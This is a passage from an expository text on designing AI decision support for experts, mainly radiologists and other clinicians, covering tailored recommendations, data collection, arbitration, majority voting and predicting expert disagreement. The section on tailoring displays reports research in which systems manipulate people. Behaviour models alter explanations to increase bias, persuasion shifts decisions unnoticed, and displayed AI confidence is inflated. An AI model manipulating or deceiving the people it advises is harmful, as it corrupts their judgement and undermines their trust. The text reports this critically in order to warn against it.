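A designer can also change the recommendation itself to suit how people will use it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) divides responses into two types. On a given case, a person either complies with the recommendation or does what they would have done without one. If people ignore recommendations on cases they are sure about, the algorithm should concentrate on the cases they are unsure about.

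Suppose a manager is considering ten job applicants who look the same to an algorithm. Five are engineers, all of whom are good, and only one of the other five is good. (These numbers are invented.) Since six of the ten are good, the most accurate single recommendation is "hire". But the manager knows who the engineers are and will hire them whatever the algorithm recommends. If the manager follows the algorithm for the other five, "hire" leads to six correct decisions out of ten, and "don't hire" leads to nine.

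McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Participants knew each applicant's intended role, and the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. As in the invented example, every engineer was good.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Most accurate for applicants who weren't engineers | 81.6% |

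The algorithm that was most accurate across all applicants would have scored 76.0% on its own, so people added almost nothing to its accuracy. They added much more when the recommendations left the engineers for them to judge.

This design depends on people reacting as the designer expects. In the invented example, a manager who obeys every recommendation would reject all five engineers and make only four correct decisions. A hospital or court that gave such recommendations to everyone could help its confident experts but harm its deferential ones. The game also made it unusually easy to follow recommendations selectively, because participants could see exactly how role and personality determined who was good. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations gave at least one wrong answer about how their algorithm worked, and the results for those 376 were too noisy to be conclusive.

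### The data a team must collect

Estimating the error rates in the opening example requires records of experts working both with and without the output, so records from a hospital that always shows it, or never does, aren't enough. McLaughlin and Spiess add that past unassisted decisions don't reveal when people will follow a recommendation, or whether having an algorithm changes their decisions on cases where it makes no recommendation.

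A team therefore needs to try each display with each expert on cases that have a reliable reference standard, and it should choose the display at random. If experts decide for themselves when to open the output, they may open it mostly on hard cases, which would make it look harmful. For every case, the team should record:

- who made the decision, and what they concluded
- what the screen showed and when, including any message that the model had deferred
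- the probability with which the system chose that display
- the correct answer, and the mix of cases the expert had recently seen

Gao and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every option has some chance of being used on every kind of case. In their main bound, halving the least-used option's chance of being used can quadruple the number of records needed. In medicine, as with random routing, the team can try only safe options on real patients.

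The amount of data needed depends on the size of the differences that matter. In the opening example, expert 1's improvement from 20% to 10% would equal two standard errors with about 100 readings in each condition. Expert 2's change from 15% to 18% would take about 1,200 readings in each condition to reach the same threshold. These numbers apply to one type of case and one display, so a team with ten experts and several displays could need tens of thousands of readings.

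*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) argues that collecting complete data on a new person under every form of support is unrealistic. It proposes a tool, Modiste, that learns during use when each person should see extra support, such as a language model's answer. Modiste outperformed a single policy for everyone only with some patterns of expertise. Where experts react alike, or the team has little data, one display for the whole group may work better.

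### Tailoring a display or steering the expert

A system that learns which display changes an expert's mind can also push that expert towards a conclusion someone else has chosen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could manipulate people's judgments or make them rely too much on AI, and call for transparency, audits and safeguards.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trained models of how people respond to AI recommendations and explanations, then used them to alter the explanations. In most tasks, the altered explanations improved people's decisions. But the same models could also be used to produce explanations that made people more biased against a protected group.

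People may not notice the influence, either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its arguments to users' circumstances raised the share who reconsidered their decisions from 35.0% to 59.2%. Users' ratings of the AI, including their trust in it, did not detectably change. A hospital that only asks its staff whether they trust a tool could therefore miss a large change in their decisions.

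The penalties in the training objective determine which decisions the system steers experts toward. In the earlier example of two ophthalmologists with different referral thresholds, a system trained to penalize missed disease heavily might learn to show the doctor with the higher threshold whatever makes them refer more often. The clinic would then have changed that doctor's threshold without discussing it with them.

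One reply to this objection is that no display is neutral. Showing everyone the same prediction also influences them, and Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that this default can do harm. But withholding an unreliable prediction is different from displaying a false one. In some of Gao and colleagues' tests, which used simulated people, the system could change the AI's displayed confidence. Telling a doctor that a model is 90% confident when it is 70% confident is deceptive, even if it makes the doctor more accurate on average.

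A hospital can allow the system only to show or withhold the model's real output, and let experts open anything withheld after they record an answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also recommends making the AI's goals and its use of personal information visible, and giving people control over personalisation. With that control, some experts will choose a display that makes them less accurate. The hospital can show them their results with each display and let them reconsider.

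## Settling cases on which experts still disagree

Experts will still disagree on some cases, however well a hospital chooses its readers and displays. The patient needs one decision, and the best way to reach it depends on why the experts disagree.

### Error, knowledge or values

Much disagreement may be error. A patient either has tuberculosis or doesn't, so if two radiologists give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, cite research on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Principles or special knowledge don't explain why someone would contradict their own earlier answer. On this view, an organisation should reduce disagreement as far as it can.

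But a lone dissenter may have seen something that everyone else missed. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and other readers arbitrate disputed cases. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, looked back at 136 women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. For 21 of these women, at least one of the two original readers had wanted a recall for more tests, but only 8 were still marked for recall after arbitration. A procedure that treats dissent as noise will lose some of what dissenters notice. But keeping every dissenter's recall would mean more false alarms, which arbitration cut from 8.7% to 3.5% of women without cancer.

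Other disagreements would remain even if nobody made mistakes and everyone shared what they knew. For example, the two ophthalmologists agreed on a patient's chance of glaucoma but not on whether to refer the patient, and no further evidence about the eye will show which of them is right. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) similarly notes that experts who grade scientific summaries can disagree because their priorities legitimately differ. When experts disagree for this reason, forcing a consensus hides a choice between priorities that someone should make openly.

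### Matching the remedy to the cause

Many disagreements don't need settling. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and an adjudicator sorted 143 of their disagreements by cause. In 39% the answers were interchangeable, and in another 36% the difference was clinically insignificant. Only 12 disagreements were clinically significant. Another 10 arose because the question or the evidence was ambiguous, which a third opinion can't fix.

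For disagreements that matter, the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Remedy | What a majority vote would do |
|---|---|---|
| An expert lacks a fact | Give everyone the fact and ask again | Fail if most voters lack it too |
| An expert misread a number or label | Explain what it means and ask again | Fail if colleagues misread it the same way |
| An expert had a momentary lapse | Get more independent opinions | Work well |
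| An expert lacks skill on this kind of case | Train the expert or reassign the cases | Let several weak readers outvote a strong one |
| Experts use different thresholds | Set a shared threshold by policy | Make the result depend on who is on the panel |
| Experts have different values | Name the person or body that decides | Impose the panel's values on the patient or defendant |

A disagreement can have more than one cause. In an invented example, two radiologists put a patient's chance of cancer at 20% and 60%, and only the second recommends a biopsy. The second has seen an older scan on which the lump was smaller. Once the first has seen it too, both say 55%, but the first still advises waiting. The older scan resolved their disagreement about the probability, but they still differ on how high it must be to justify a biopsy. An organisation can separate these two causes by asking each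 expert for a probability, a recommendation and the fact that mattered most, then letting them exchange facts and answer again.

A screening programme can reasonably set one threshold for everybody, and a legislature can do the same for bail. When the consequences fall mainly on one patient who can weigh them, the patient should usually decide. The organisation should settle who decides before a dispute arises. Otherwise, the most senior or most stubborn person will tend to decide.

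### A second reader

A second reader can either check the first reader's answer or judge the case without seeing that answer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied the first approach in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing marks made by either an AI or one of five other radiologists. In the published counts, which treat each breast separately, the second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 mistakes but also changed 68 correct answers to wrong ones.

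The second readers scrutinized the AI's readings more closely than their colleagues'. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Telling second readers whether a person or the AI had read first raised the share of mistakes they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms, and the second readers' extra scrutiny didn't make up for them.

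### Majority votes and shared advice

A vote nearly always produces an answer. In *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography*, three readers graded how well patients had been positioned. They were unanimous on 30% of the ordinary cases, and a majority vote settled another 67%. Only 2.5% of the ordinary cases and 6% of the challenging ones needed an adjudicator.

Whether the majority is right is a separate matter. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for voting to work: each voter must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. If three experts are each right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

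p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Suppose that in half the cases all three experts copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. The vote is then right only 80% of the time in those cases, so overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80%, or 84.8%. This halves the benefit of having three experts, although each expert is still right 80% of the time.

The loss is easy to miss because the experts may never discuss the case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting paper, describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and students diagnosed ear conditions from 21 images with invented AI advice that was wrong for three of them. With the advice, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% and agreement rose to a kappa of 0.60. But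 the accuracy gap between images with correct advice and those with wrong advice also widened.

Shared advice doesn't always make errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from 30 CT scans, then calculated how every possible group of three novices would have voted.

| | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Expected accuracy if errors were independent |
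|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| AI during the task | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

Without AI, the votes fell 5.1 points short of what independent errors would have given, compared with 2.3 points with AI. The novices seem to have made many of the same mistakes when working alone, and the AI corrected some of them. They also disagreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. The fall to 84.8% in the earlier calculation comes from copying the model, not merely seeing its output. Experienced doctors may gain less from shared advice, because they should make fewer beginners' mistakes.

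A vote cannot produce the right diagnosis when every voter is wrong. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis on 8 of 150 cases, and on 7 of those 8, every physician who answered was also wrong.

### Independent judgements first

Experts may not resist a wrong AI output, so it is safer to collect their independent judgements before showing it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested one such procedure, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

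If two people and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, consulting the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI gives the same 89.6% accuracy as a vote of all three. The second person is needed in only 32% of cases.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

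| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Tiebreaker reached the right answer | First person reached the right answer after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 71% | 34% |
| AI was wrong | 47% | 80% |

People who had already given an answer tended to keep it, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. At these rates, the tiebreaker does better overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of the disagreements, and in these datasets the AI was right in roughly 60%. In a hospital whose AI is usually wrong when it contradicts a specialist, a tiebreaker would therefore probably do worse than the specialist.

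The procedure also takes more work, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. It was simulated from answers that people gave alone, so a real tiebreaker who knows that a case is disputed might behave differently.

Asking the first expert to reconsider is cheaper but leaves many errors uncorrected. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions. After seeing them, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses but also abandoned some correct ones.

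*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a way to apply the rule in a clinic. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case goes to a consensus meeting if either radiologist finds it suspicious or the AI gives it the highest risk score. The AI's result is available at the meeting.

### Arbitration

Warren and colleagues ran the largest test of arbitration with AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. They compared readings by two humans with readings by one human and an AI from Google. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. After arbitration, one human with AI detected 49.2% of cancers and two humans detected 48.0%, with similar false alarms. Both percentages are low because the cancers counted include those found up to about three years later.

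Replacing a reader with the AI saved work but increased arbitrations by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% even if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. The saving also depends on the number of arbiters. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the main AI workflow would reduce human readings by 31% with one arbiter per case, but only 19% with three.

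The arbiters overruled the AI on 74% of the healthy women it flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the arbiters had good reason to reject its marks. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer's location.

Private information may have contributed to these mistakes. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with AI. The arbiters could compare these with the new images, but the AI couldn't. An arbiter who saw no change might have felt safe dismissing the AI's warning.

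Organisations often choose a senior person to arbitrate, but test results are a better basis for the choice than seniority. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted 66% of the AI recommendations that conflicted with their first diagnosis, while senior residents accepted 84%. When the professors rejected the advice, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases, a similar rate to the senior residents' 14 of 30. Berger and colleagues ranked people by measured accuracy instead. Even the most accurate first readers did 5.6 points better with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice, but they did 2.9 points worse with one from the least accurate third.

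Another arbiter might also have decided differently. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical experts to decide whether disputed sections of chatbot answers contained factual errors. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they labelled nearly everything an error, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. Professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, agreed on 67% of a different set of sections.

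Cecil and Freedman also show why an organisation shouldn't review only the cases on which people disagree. They used a language model to look for errors that the first annotators had missed. This added 389 sections to the 402 on which annotators disagreed, and the adjudicators found errors in most of the combined set. The language model missed some errors that people had caught, so both sources were needed.

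### Structured discussion

Discussion can bring out a missing fact or an unclear rule, which a vote can't do. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, two experts checked facts in AI-written conclusions, discussed their disagreements and then checked a new set. They agreed more in the second round, and a third doctor settled the remaining disagreements. In an earlier study, *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators who had discussed some documents also agreed more on 15 new ones. They had apparently learned a shared way to apply the questions, rather than just giving in to each other on the documents they discussed.

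Both studies measured agreement, not accuracy, and people can agree because they defer to the majority. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) warns that conformity can weaken critical judgement and let majority advice dominate. A chair can reduce this risk by having everyone submit an answer and a reason before anyone speaks.

Evidence on whether discussion beats voting comes mainly from discussions between language models. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, several copies of one model answered 325 medical exam questions. A majority vote was right on 91.7%, and the consensus after discussion was right on 94.7%. On seven questions, all the copies gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to discuss. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found, however, that AI agents mostly repeated their initial views and often left conflicts unresolved.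 People may do better because they can bring new knowledge to a discussion, or worse because they have reputations to protect.

Discussion among doctors may correct a bias that a vote would preserve. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tend to grade diabetic eye disease as milder than a group does after discussing the case. If most voters share this tendency, the majority grade will also be too low.

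### Finding a colleague who may dissent

An expert who doubts an AI recommendation could ask a colleague for a second opinion, but a colleague whose judgments usually match the model's will add little. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) presents a way to find a colleague who is likely to disagree with the recommendation.

The method starts with a model trained on many experts' past judgements. For a new case, it calculates how the model's prediction would change if one expert's past judgements counted slightly more:

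influence of an expert = change in predicted probability / small increase in that expert's weight

It then recommends the expert whose influence would move the probability furthest away from the model's answer. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that an image is good enough to use, and so recommends "yes". Giving more weight to Dr A would raise the probability to 61%, and giving the same extra weight to Dr B would lower it to 57%, so the system would suggest asking Dr B. If no expert's influence lowered the probability, the system could not suggest anyone.

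De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on six physicians' ratings of image quality in 98 colposcopies, which are examinations of the cervix. In cases where the physicians disagreed, the influence method found someone who disagreed with the model 72% of the time. Training a separate model of each physician, which needs more data per person, succeeded 64% of the time. There were only about 65 such cases, so the difference is roughly five cases. The influence method also spread requests more evenly among the physicians.

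A dissenting colleague may be wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether decisions improved. The method can also find a colleague likely to support the model, so an organisation should prevent people from using it to seek only agreement. Like routing, it can't help with random lapses.

### Predicting which cases will divide experts

If an organisation could predict disagreement, it could arrange a second opinion in advance for the cases that need it most. Raghu and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. They measured disagreement on an image as the probability that two randomly chosen grades differ:

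disagreement = 1 − sum of (share of doctors giving each grade)²

If half the doctors give a 2 and half give a 3, this is 0.5. If all of them agree, it is 0.

Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict disagreement directly, rather than training it to predict the grades and treating its uncertainty as a sign of disagreement. They did this because a model can be uncertain about a grade that doctors agree on, if the doctors know things that the image doesn't show. Suppose that among patients with similar images, half have a medical history that leads every doctor to give a 1, and half have one that leads every doctor to give a 3. A model that predicts grades from the images would give 1 and 3 equal probability, even though the doctors would agree on every patient.

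The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of scoring a randomly chosen image with high disagreement above one with low disagreement. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best version of the indirect approach reached 0.77. In a separate test, the researchers ranked images by how far individual doctors' grades were from the grade a group reached after discussion. The model's ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, so it could help a clinic choose cases for a second opinion without asking five doctors to grade each one.

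Images that are hard for AI also tend to divide experts. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found 823 images of skin lesions that all their neural networks misclassified. If the networks' errors had been independent, there would have been at most about three. Six experienced dermatologists examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with one another (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.28 on the difficult images and 0.46 on the others. They classified 30% of the difficult images correctly, compared with 66% of the others.

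The two sets contained different mixtures of diseases, which can affect kappa. The sets were also extremes, so the results don't show how well the method would sort ordinary images. A clinic can't know that every network is wrong until it knows the diagnosis, so it would need an earlier warning sign, such as a disagreement score like Raghu and colleagues'. Such a score may work less well for written answers, since disagreements among the HealthBench physicians were hard to predict.

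Poor image quality is one warning sign that a clinic can check for immediately. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the difficult set. When an image is poor, the clinic should retake it before asking for another opinion.
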